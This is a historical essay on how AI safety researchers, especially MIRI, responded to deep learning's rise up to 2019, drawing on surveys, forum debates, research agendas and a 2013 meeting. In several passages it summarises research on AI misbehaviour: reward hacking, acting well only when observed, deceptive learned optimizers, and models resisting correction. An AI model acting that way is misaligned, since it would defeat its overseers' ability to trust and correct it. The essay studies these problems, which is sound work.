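The change of wording made a thousandfold difference to the probability respondents gave for a date 20 years away. Those asked about tasks gave a probability high enough to justify a serious research programme, while those asked about jobs, after first considering several particular ones, gave a probability that most people would ignore. Answers also depended on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Asked when the chance for all tasks would reach 50 percent, they gave a median of 40 years, but asked for the chance within 40 years, they gave only 30 percent. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave 30 years, compared with 74 for those who took theirs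 in North America.

Most of these researchers had evidently not settled on a forecast, so their answers are weak evidence about whether general AI was near or decades away. Grace and colleagues did not ask which method would produce it.

They did ask what had driven recent progress, which is more relevant to the scaling hypothesis. They asked some respondents how much AI would have advanced over the past decade if computing costs had fallen by a factor of five instead of the actual 20, and others how much it would have advanced with half as much progress in algorithms. The median answer to both questions was 50 percent less. Only about 60 people answered each question, but the typical researcher among them thought cheaper computing had mattered about as much as new ideas. A researcher could believe this about the past decade without thinking that more computing would be enough to reach human-level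 AI.

Other questions concerned AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk because of the goals people give it. Seventy percent of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Even respondents who knew the technology well and took the danger seriously often thought that 2016 was too early to do anything about it.

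### Two arguments on the forums

In 2015 MIRI opened an online forum for its kind of research, and some readers objected that it would not cover current AI techniques. One defender replied that the narrow scope was essential because the forum was meant for groundwork that would still hold for AI smarter than people, and that there were plenty of other places to discuss the latest methods.

A critic answered that theory and practice usually advance together. The critic said that recommendation software was probably already showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, and that aligning such software with its creators' values would be useful practice for the larger problem. The critic also thought that work on ideal agents with unlimited computing power was probably a complete waste, because no real AI would resemble them. General AI might be only 10 to 15 years away, the critic argued, and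 a theory that ignored practicalities would be useless until it was nearly finished.

A researcher who was working for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI said they would welcome a post about whether deep learning could learn human values, but not one about its scores on standard tests. The researcher argued that a problem is easier to solve if one first assumes unlimited computing power, and that methods that work on weak systems might fail on much stronger ones. They thought general AI was fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They said partial solutions might be worth having by then anyway, but they did not know a good way to make them.

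The critic's complaint about MIRI looks prescient now, but the critic also expected the first superhuman AI to be a "hodge-podge" of many special-purpose techniques and believed that no single family of methods provided general intelligence. That is almost the opposite of expecting deep learning to succeed. Another participant came closer, remarking that neural networks had been around forever and made progress every time computers got faster. The critic's best argument did not depend on predicting which method would win, because studying real systems would have been useful in any case.

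A year later, in March 2016, a LessWrong commenter raised the question more directly, writing that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks and asking whether MIRI should rethink its approach. The commenter had concluded that AI research was more incremental and predictable than people on the site had believed, and that a small team in a garage was probably not the main danger. They suggested studying the strengths and weaknesses of modern networks, especially how well the networks handled unfamiliar data, so that researchers could predict where the next big gains would come and which parts of the safety problem would become easy or hard. The commenter asked whether anyone at MIRI was doing this.

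Another participant asked what MIRI would do with the results. It might try to persuade neural network researchers to work on the hard parts of safety, but they had little reason to trust its judgement because it had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists. A different organisation would have a better chance, though the researchers would still have strong incentives to race towards the next advance in capability. This participant thought that MIRI was betting on its unusual approach to AI turning out much easier or better than the mainstream one, an outcome that looked "increasingly unlikely but still not impossible". Working on neural networks did not seem obviously better, because it was also unlikely to succeed.

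Someone else replied that the remark about small teams was hindsight bias, and that MIRI's approach had been a reasonable hedge given what people knew at the time. So the dispute already had its present form in 2016, before anyone had trained a large language model.

The exchange shows that at least one outsider drew the critics' conclusion from public evidence and proposed a sensible response that would have taken few resources. It doesn't show how many people agreed. The reply is just as informative, because its writer thought neural networks were probably winning and still saw little that MIRI could usefully do about it. In terms of the earlier formula, the two disagreed mainly about *b*, the good that the work would do, and much less about *p*.

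### At least ten percent in twenty years

Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, was by 2016 planning to spend large sums on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. By this term he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He called the estimate moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more.

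Karnofsky gave surveys little weight because he thought respondents mostly answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Steinhardt had criticised MIRI's logical approach in 2013. The three researchers, together with three others, were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI still could not do. The list did not seem especially long, many items might share a solution, and many might be solved by further work on deep learning. No item clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates implied a probability of at least 10 percent.

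Daniel Dewey, who would publish a sceptical review of MIRI's mathematical research in 2017, gave Karnofsky a list of recent advances. On one standard test of speech recognition, the error rate had fallen from about 24 percent to 16 percent in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to about 8 percent by 2015. On ImageNet, the best system now made fewer errors than a trained human. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether AlphaGo should have surprised anyone, for much the same reasons as Brundage. He was more impressed by how many different tasks deep learning could handle. He thought it unclear where its limits lay, "if anywhere", and saw a real possibility that one to three further breakthroughs of similar importance would be enough.

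This is probably the best forecast about deep learning that anyone in the safety field had put in writing up to that date. It has obvious weaknesses. The three advisers were Karnofsky's friends, as he pointed out, and people who work on a method tend to be optimistic about it. He could not publish most of the conversations behind the number. But he stated a probability, explained what would have lowered it, and did not claim that deep learning was certain to succeed.

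He also had to decide whether AI's history of failed predictions should make him discount the new ones. Muehlhauser (2016), who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, checked that history in the original sources and concluded that hopes for general AI had peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow commercial tasks.

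Some famous examples of early overoptimism about AI also turned out to be doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

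Karnofsky concluded from this work that there had been at least one real period of excessive optimism, which justified discounting later forecasts somewhat, but not heavily. That seems right, because one big false alarm in the field's first two decades is weak evidence about forecasts made 40 years later by people who knew about it. Muehlhauser, careful about hindsight, guessed that he would have found Dreyfus's criticisms persuasive in the 1960s but said he could not be confident of that.

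### The first agendas for machine learning

Three proposals for safety research on machine learning appeared in the next few months. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues, described five problems that a learning system might cause by accident, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess because its reward depended on seeing no mess. It might do something disastrous while experimenting, or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it had trained. If people could check its work only occasionally, it might learn to do well only when checked.

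Amodei explained the thinking behind such work in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Most research had gone into making machines predict and act, using goals that are easy to specify, such as winning at Go. People might get complicated goals wrong if general AI arrived before they had much practice specifying them. He wanted safety research to be useful as ordinary machine learning too, because experiments would then show researchers whether their ideas worked. He expected companies to underinvest in it even so, since much of the benefit would come later. Amodei thought the work most urgent if general AI needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling".

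Christiano based a research programme on that possibility. In March 2016 people on LessWrong were already debating a scheme of his for training AI to defer to human judgement, which he intended to work with almost any learning method. In November he argued for prosaic alignment, which meant working on the case where existing methods were enough. He argued that researchers could start on this case immediately, because they already had the ingredients to study, and that it would leave the least time to prepare. He also argued that if the problem proved impossible to solve for such systems, the world would benefit from knowing that early.

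Christiano needed only a modest probability *p* of this outcome, because he had reasons to think *b* was high. Ngo and others have since disputed whether the research strategy was sound, but that is a separate question. Everything the argument used was available in 2016, and nearly all of it was available in 2014.

MIRI made a similar argument for its new programme in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in July 2016 by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. They reasoned that general AI was more likely to use techniques like those of 2016 if it arrived within a couple of decades, so MIRI should put some of its effort into that case. The programme's eight research problems included how a system could notice that its training data left a question open and then ask a person, and how people could supervise a system that knew more than they did. Three researchers,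 about half of MIRI's research staff, planned to spend most of their time on the programme.

The programme had produced few results when Taylor and another of the three left MIRI in 2017 and the third moved to a research centre at Berkeley. MIRI did not rebuild it, and by 2018 was instead looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than deep learning. This fits Bensinger's explanation that MIRI considered deep networks too hard to align.

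### Four years of waiting

By the end of 2016, the field had gone from watching deep learning to having more than a small team work on it. *Concrete Problems* had six authors. If each gave half their time to safety, they and MIRI's three researchers would amount to about six full-time people, or 12 to 20 percent of a field of 30 to 50. The estimate is rough, but that is a respectable share for a method whose prospects were still in dispute. Lake and colleagues were on one side and Karnofsky's advisers on the other, and a careful person could have given deep learning anything from a 10 to a 50 percent chance of leading to general AI.

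The field's pace in the four years before that is harder to defend. Nothing in *Concrete Problems* depended on AlphaGo. Its example of the robot and the vase could have appeared in a paper in 2013, and Szegedy and his colleagues showed that year how easily networks could be fooled. Christiano's argument needed only a modest chance that existing methods would be enough, which was reasonable to assume after deep learning's successes in 2012. By early 2015, when MIRI's forum was debating whether current methods were on topic, DeepMind had published its Atari results and deep networks were doing well at translation. Even a sceptic's forecast would by then have justified having a few people work on neural networks.

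Some of the delay was outside the field's control. OpenAI, where several of the new safety researchers soon worked, was founded in December 2015. Few machine learning researchers wanted to be associated with worries about superhuman AI before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Fewer researchers would have been willing to write a paper like *Concrete Problems* in 2013, and probably fewer people would have read it.

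But waiting also had drawbacks that people could see at the time. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that neural network researchers would listen to MIRI was describing a result of MIRI's own choices, since MIRI had spent years earning the respect of mathematicians. One or two people publishing at machine learning conferences from 2013 would have given MIRI some standing in the field by 2016, and some colleagues to replace the three researchers who left.

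## 2019: language models and the argument over scale

In 2019 deep learning systems beat leading players at video games much messier than Go. But the year's most important evidence about general AI came from GPT-2, a text-predicting network that OpenAI introduced in February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). A month later Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a short, widely read argument for relying on computing power. Many well-informed people still doubted that larger networks would be enough for general AI.

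### What GPT-2 learned by predicting text

GPT-2 is a language model, a network trained to continue a piece of text. It reads up to 1,024 fragments, mostly words and parts of words, and assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 fragments that might come next. Its error is *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually followed. Training lowers the average error and needs no human labels, because the text contains the right answers.

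Predicting text well sometimes takes other skills, such as translation. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. One page quoted someone who hated the word "perfume" and thought it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A network that can translate will give "parfum" a higher probability. Because predicting the answer is part of predicting the text, a perfect predictor could in principle do any task that people demonstrate in writing, but nobody knew how close a real network would come.

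Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on tasks they had not trained it to do. To get a summary, they gave it a news article followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people online often write before a summary. To get a translation, they showed it some pairs of English and French sentences and left the last pair unfinished.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a passage | 63.2% | Previous record 59.2%, people over 95% |
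| Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | Previous record 63.7%, people over 92% |
| Answer questions about a passage | 55 | People 89 |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarise a news article | 21.4 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| Answer general-knowledge questions | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that could look things up |

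(The scores without percentage signs measure overlap with reference answers, out of 100.)

GPT-2 was tested on many tasks and did poorly on most of them. On questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but its summaries were barely better than random sentences. Radford got 14 of 100 general-knowledge questions right, far better than GPT-2 did. The translation score was the most surprising result because the team had filtered out non-English pages, leaving about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than earlier research of this kind had used.

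Memorised test answers explain little of GPT-2's performance. On average, 3.2 percent of the eight-word sequences in the standard language-modelling tests also appeared in its training text. When the team removed every overlapping passage from the test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

The team also trained three smaller versions, and performance generally improved with size. On the last-word test, the four networks scored 46.0, 55.5, 60.1 and 63.2 percent as the number of weights grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion. An enthusiast could point out that every increase had helped, and that even the largest network had not yet learned all it could from its training text. A sceptic could answer that the gain from each doubling in size had fallen from about six points to three, and that at that rate a network would have to be over a thousand times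 larger to match people.

OpenAI expected more data and computing power to improve the scores further. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half its attempts were reasonable.

### Why text was better evidence of generality than games

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a professional level in 2019, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2*. In both games, players have incomplete information and must make thousands of decisions. But each program could play only its own game. DeepMind's MuZero was more general, since the same learning method mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, but it still needed a separately trained network for each game.

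GPT-2 used one set of weights for every task, and users could change the task by changing the input text. It also didn't need a simulator or a clear winner, as AlphaGo had, and those requirements had limited what AlphaGo's success implied about other work. People do much of their intellectual work in writing, so a method that improves at text in general may improve at many jobs.

GPT-2 also weakened the two main reasons for doubt in 2012, the cost of labelled data and the difficulty of language, because it had learned without labels and could stay coherent for a page or more. A careful forecaster should therefore have raised the probability that deep learning would lead to general AI. It was much less clear how far to raise it, because nobody had much experience comparing a system that did many things badly with systems that did one thing extremely well.

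### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the falling cost of computation. Sutton observed that most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, which makes building in what people know about the problem the obvious way to improve a program. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress levels off, and eventually someone gets much further with a general method that can use far more computation. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving without limit as computation grows, so Sutton wanted researchers to build in ways of discovering things, not what people had already discovered.

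His evidence was the history of four areas. In chess, Deep Blue relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a 1970s competition against programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features.

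Four successes chosen by an advocate are weak evidence for a general law. A reviewer of the year's safety research for donors found Sutton fairly persuasive but wondered whether he had cherry-picked his examples, because finance still relied heavily on features that people understand. The claim is also hard to refute, because wherever built-in knowledge still works better, a believer can say that general methods have not yet had enough computing power.

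Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, where he argued that human ingenuity had only moved somewhere else. People had designed the convolutional layers in image networks and had to create the huge labelled datasets. Brooks added that image networks still lacked things they needed, such as a sense of an object's true colour. One network had read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) paired Brooks with the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson, who also thought that Sutton's examples depended on a lot of human design.

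Sutton had already conceded that networks use convolution. The point about labels applied better to ImageNet than to GPT-2, which had come out a month earlier. Even so, people had designed GPT-2's network, and votes by Reddit users had helped select its training text.

Brooks also raised the serious objection that chips were improving more slowly and that only very large companies could afford the biggest networks. According to Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, a run that cost $1 million would cost about $1.5 billion three years later unless computation became cheaper. Such growth could not last long, but companies with billions to spend could keep it going for a while.

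Sutton's argument that general methods beat built-in knowledge does not imply the scaling hypothesis. Someone could accept his argument and still expect general AI to need a learning method that nobody had invented, rather than more computation for an existing one. GPT-2 was also an awkward example of his lesson, because Sutton wanted agents that could make discoveries as people do, and GPT-2 had learned from what people had already written. He made much the same complaint about language models in 2025.

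Experts had not settled on Sutton's view either. The week before Brooks replied to Sutton, he attended a workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences, where he found more support for designing networks to suit their tasks than for adding computing power.

### Doubts about skill and common sense

François Chollet, a Google researcher who had written a popular software library for deep learning, objected to the way the field measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, for example, had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of *Dota 2*.

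Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Apart from some weighting, his formula averages *G*/(*P* + *E*) over a range of tasks, where *G* is how far a task differs from what the system has met before, *P* is the relevant knowledge it started with, and *E* is the relevant experience it gained. If two systems reach the same skill at a task, but one needed ten times as much knowledge and experience, that system scores a tenth as much.

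Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet thought that no existing machine learning technique could make much progress on them.

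That was a good prediction about simply making language models larger. ARC remained very hard for them until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a language model also trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 76 percent on one version. The safety field had less reason to take comfort from Chollet's definition, because a system that needs a thousand times more text than a person needs to learn can still become very capable and do just as much harm.

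Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader case in *Rebooting AI* (September 2019). They argued that deep learning needed too much data and was opaque and brittle, and that machines needed explicit knowledge of time, space and causality before people could trust them in hospitals or on roads. They wanted systems that combined learning with symbolic reasoning. In January 2020 Marcus published examples of GPT-2 failing at simple common sense. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen.

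These were real failures, and in 2019 nobody could prove that larger networks would overcome them. Shah's review gave the usual answer that some neural network could presumably represent any missing ability, so what mattered was how large it had to be and how long training would take to find it. This is a fair reply to the claim that networks cannot reason about causes at all, but it does not show that training would find such a network at an affordable cost.

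The safety field had paid some attention to these critics. In August 2019 AI Impacts published an interview with Davis, who was sceptical about the risk from AI, and a list of arguments, many of them from Marcus, that current methods would not lead to human-level AI. *Rebooting AI* also shared MIRI's distrust of networks that nobody could interpret.

### Taylor's complaint about short timelines

In *The AI Timelines Scam* (July 2019), Taylor, by then a former MIRI researcher, argued that social and financial pressures were leading people to exaggerate how soon general AI would arrive. Funders favour people with dramatic plans, so a field can look closer to success than it is. People who expected general AI soon also tended to argue for secrecy, saying that publishing ideas might be dangerous, which made it hard for outsiders to check their reasons.

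The complaint about secrecy had some basis. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had short timelines, and Amodei had written about the power of scale in an unpublished document. Outsiders could not tell whether such people had good private evidence or had talked one another into their views. But Taylor's argument gives little information about the true date, because honest people with dangerous knowledge would also keep quiet. The person who reviewed the year's research for donors made this point when calling the word "scam" too harsh. Much of the evidence was also public by 2019, including the GPT-2 paper.

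Taylor also worked on the technical question. In March 2019 the Median Group, a small research organisation she had helped to found, published a rough estimate of what it would take to train general AI by deep reinforcement learning. The group concluded that this was not a credible route in the near term. GPT-2 was trained by a quite different method, so someone could accept the estimate and still think that language models might lead to general AI first.

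### A survey after GPT-2

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and they reported the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). About 300 researchers answered the questions on human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that could together do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2060.

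Grace and colleagues had found almost the same date in 2016, although they had asked about every task instead of 90 percent of them. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their median date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change could easily have been chance. Researchers did bring forward their forecasts for several nearer milestones.

GPT-2 had therefore not persuaded the typical researcher that general AI was close. The survey did not ask which method would produce general AI, so it cannot show how many respondents thought scaling would. Its results still make it hard to argue that the importance of GPT-2 was obvious to informed people at the time.

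### Where the safety field's effort went

By 2019 much of the safety field worked on neural networks, although most of that work did not involve language models.

One line of research was training with human feedback. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues got a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to a version of GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its stories more cheerful. When they used 60,000 comparisons to improve its summaries, it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, because the people comparing summaries disliked errors and copied sentences rarely contain them.

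Human judgement becomes less useful when a system's work is too difficult for people to check. In debate, one proposed solution, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested a toy version in which a neural network acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two debaters chose them. In amplification, another proposal, a person splits a difficult question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer, and a new assistant then learns to imitate the whole team. Ought, a small organisation in San Francisco, studied this kind of splitting with volunteers and had begun to use GPT-2 for some of the answers.

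Interpretability researchers, who tried to find out what networks had learned, mostly studied image networks. In March 2019 a team from OpenAI and Google that included Olah published a map of the features inside one such network. The map suggested that the network recognised great white sharks partly by something that looked like the stitching on a baseball. When the team pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the whale as a great white shark.

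DeepMind and OpenAI did not publish what their safety teams cost, so no complete account of the field's budget exists. Among independent groups, MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019, the Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell about $2 million, and Ought about $1 million. MIRI accounted for about two thirds of these three groups' spending. That December, it told donors that it had doubled its research team in two years (MIRI, 2019).

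### MIRI's undisclosed research

Outsiders could not tell what most of that money had bought. In November 2018 MIRI said it would keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific reason to publish, because it worried that insights into how minds work might help others build dangerous AI. The donors' reviewer, who admired MIRI's research and had given it money for many years, declined to give in 2019 because there was too little to judge. The reviewer acknowledged that secrecy might be necessary, but noted that a group with nothing worth publishing would look the same from outside. In December 2020 MIRI said that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed.

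MIRI's leaders did not expect to avoid machine learning entirely. In a 2018 online discussion, a participant relayed the view of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director since 2015. Soares thought that if people managed to build aligned general AI at all, it would most likely combine ordinary machine learning with components that looked nothing like the machine learning of the time. This forecast about aligned AI is compatible with a high probability that somebody would build an unsafe general AI from neural networks alone, so the success of deep learning has not refuted it.

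The reasoning behind it came from an analogy with evolution, which Yudkowsky had explained in an interview that year. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced people who have hundreds of other goals and rarely care about spreading their genes as much as possible. Training a network hard on one objective might likewise produce an intelligent system with different goals. Christiano thought this problem was important but much easier to solve. He thought breeding a docile animal was a better comparison, because developers could test for unwanted goals during training and use a slightly weaker AI to supervise each new one, whereas nobody had controlled what evolution would make people want.

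*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, was one of MIRI's few major publications of 2019. It described how training might produce a network that pursues its own objective and behaves well only while doing so serves that objective. The donors' reviewer classed the paper as agent foundations, but it is just as much about deep learning. Any count of who was working on what in 2019 depends on how such papers are classified.

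### Too little deep learning, or too little language

In 2019, safety teams at two of the leading AI companies studied neural networks, as did Russell's centre. Most of the technical proposals in Shah's review, which linked to more than 300 articles, concerned systems that learn. It is therefore wrong to say that the field as a whole did too little work on deep learning, though a critic could still say that it did too little on large language models.

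MIRI is a partial exception, but it had a better excuse than in 2012. Once many people were working on neural networks, a researcher looking for alternatives was at least doing something few others did. The stronger criticism is that MIRI, with two thirds of the budget just described, spent most of its money on research that nobody outside the organization could evaluate. Donors could make that criticism at the time, and at least one did.

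The criticism about language models is better supported. Shah's review of about 10,000 words mentioned GPT-2 only twice, both times in passing. A commenter was surprised that safety researchers had paid so little attention to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples of correct answers, since it was by far the most common way to teach machine learning systems what people value. OpenAI had extended work on human feedback to language models, and Ought was experimenting with them, but few others were.

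The field had reasonable grounds for not moving faster. GPT-2 was less than a year old, reinforcement learning had also made impressive progress that year, and surveyed researchers had not changed their minds about general AI. GPT-2 was also too weak for some of the most important experiments. In February 2019, Irving and his colleague Amanda Askell argued that researchers should test debate with people playing the AI systems, because machines could not yet argue well enough in ordinary language.

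Safety researchers had also begun to discuss, in general terms, a central problem with such models. In December 2019 Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised a dilemma raised by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher. If developers train a powerful system by a safe method from the start, it will probably fall behind its competitors. If they first train it by the most effective method and try to make it safe afterwards, it may already have goals of its own and resist correction. Shah suggested doing both kinds of training at once. Companies have mostly tried to make language models safe after the initial training, and Kokotajlo described the danger of this without needing to predict that language models would become the leading approach.

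None of this explains why so few people outside OpenAI ran experiments on language models. OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately, a larger one in May and the full model in November, so a graduate student could have studied one cheaply. Even researchers who doubted that scaling up language models would lead to general AI had reason to study them, because debate and amplification both depend on machines that can discuss difficult questions with people, and any AI that takes instructions in ordinary language has to interpret them. The safety field therefore needed people who understood language models, and in 2019 it had perhaps a handful.

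## Two reviews of MIRI's strategy written before the result was known

Kamin and Rachlinski could measure hindsight because some of their students judged the city before any flood. Nobody can now recruit a similar group for MIRI, since anyone who knows enough to judge it also knows how well deep learning has done. The best substitute is criticism that people wrote at the time. If informed critics already objected to MIRI's research in 2013, their objection does not depend on hindsight. Their reasons matter as much as their verdict, because a critic could have been right about MIRI without foreseeing anything about deep learning.

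Two long documents allow this kind of check. One is the transcript of the October 2013 meeting, at which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended MIRI's strategy to Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. The other is Dewey's 2017 review of MIRI's mathematical research. Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety.

### The fastest route and the safe one

Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript the following January. MIRI had edited and paraphrased it for clarity and privacy, so the wording is not always exact, but the editing was finished years before anyone had trained a large language model.

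Early on, Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, said that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". (A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work.) MIRI did not study these methods, and he explained why by comparing AI with autopilot software. Engineers who write autopilot software need guarantees about how it will behave, so they don't use the design that takes the least effort. Muehlhauser thought that people who put safety first would likewise build something very different from the kluge.

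Yudkowsky went further, saying he had never had much hope of approaching a project 30 years later, when it was about to finish a general AI, and handing over results that would make the AI safe. He knew of no technique for making a powerful system safe if it was built from arbitrary parts. He said people might reuse some of the parts but probably could not add a safe architecture on top.

Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree. The more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add safety to a system. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but far more effort to persuade developers to do it. AI companies have since mostly chosen to add it late, and nobody yet knows whether that will work for much more capable systems.

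Amodei wanted to know which parts of an AI had to be transparent. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine that Google, "maybe within 10 or 20 years", built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex and broad enough to help fly a plane or guide a robot. The system would work by statistical learning, much like a neural network. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a safe AI.

Yudkowsky first asked whether the vision system would work the same way as the brain. He said that most of the cortex may run on a single algorithm, and that a machine using it could probably do much more than see. He was "basically happy" to include a system that only did vision. He would accept learned components that formed beliefs about the world if people understood the algorithm that trained them. He was more nervous about components that chose actions, and most nervous about any that chose how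 the AI rewrote itself, because a mistake in those could permanently change the AI's goals. He also limited his approval to the computing power available at the time.

This division of labour fits today's systems badly, because a language model uses the same weights to represent the world and to choose what to write. The critics didn't raise that possibility either. In his question about the cortex, Yudkowsky came closer than they did to the idea that one learning method might do nearly everything.

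### What testing can prove

The longest argument was about whether testing could show that an AI was safe. Yudkowsky trusted statistics when the next case came from the same source as those already tested. If someone draws 1,000 items at random from a barrel and all are good, the chance that the next is bad is about one in a thousand. But an AI that became much smarter than people would have options that none of its tests had covered.

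His example was an AI whose goal is to make people smile, and which at first can only do this by making them happy. After it does so 10,000 times in a row, its programmers conclude that it is safe. Then it finds a way to produce smiling faces directly, and fills the world with them. Its goal never changed, but the programmers had misunderstood it.

Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. A system that could predict what makes people smile would need a detailed understanding of people, and it seemed strange that a system with that understanding would have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous.

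Yudkowsky answered that this was true of beliefs but not of goals. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and then either corrects its beliefs or stops working, but an AI with the wrong goal can keep working well. This seems the strongest argument either side made at the meeting, and it applies to neural networks as much as to any other design. OpenAI's GPT-2 summariser, which learned to copy whole sentences, was a harmless example.

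Yudkowsky wanted something like proof only for the core of the AI, where it changed itself, and probabilities for the rest. He thought logic was a poor way to describe the outside world and did not expect to prove theorems about it. As Amodei observed, everyone accepted that predicting a general AI would be extremely complicated. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to try harder for formal guarantees, while Steinhardt saw it as a reason to rely on them less.

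Steinhardt also predicted that as people wanted AI to pursue goals that were hard to specify by hand, they would find ways for it to learn them. Researchers had already worked out from an expert's driving how much the driver preferred smooth roads to bumpy or slippery ones. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that there would still be no one in 30 years. The backflip experiment by Christiano, Amodei and colleagues came four years later.

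Yudkowsky had also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump, which is hard to reconcile with chatbots that can discuss moral philosophy. Steinhardt was closer to the truth and described the problem with language models well. He thought an AI would form concepts of the things people care about just to predict people, but that nothing would automatically connect those concepts to its actions.

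### Neural networks that had "lost"

In a brief exchange at the meeting, Yudkowsky recalled a time when researchers had admired neural networks even though nobody understood them. Steinhardt said that neural networks were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around".

Yudkowsky then distinguished the old networks from deep belief networks, a newer kind whose layers learn one at a time. He thought these had better theoretical support and were more transparent. Steinhardt called them "new branding", though he agreed that researchers now liked methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals.

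AlexNet had won its contest a year before the meeting, and Google had bought Hinton's company seven months before it. Yudkowsky's remark was therefore already wrong when he made it, and a graduate student corrected it immediately. The remark was offhand, and he did know that some deep networks were doing well. But anyone who had been watching deep learning, which was the weakest form of response to it, would not have made that remark.

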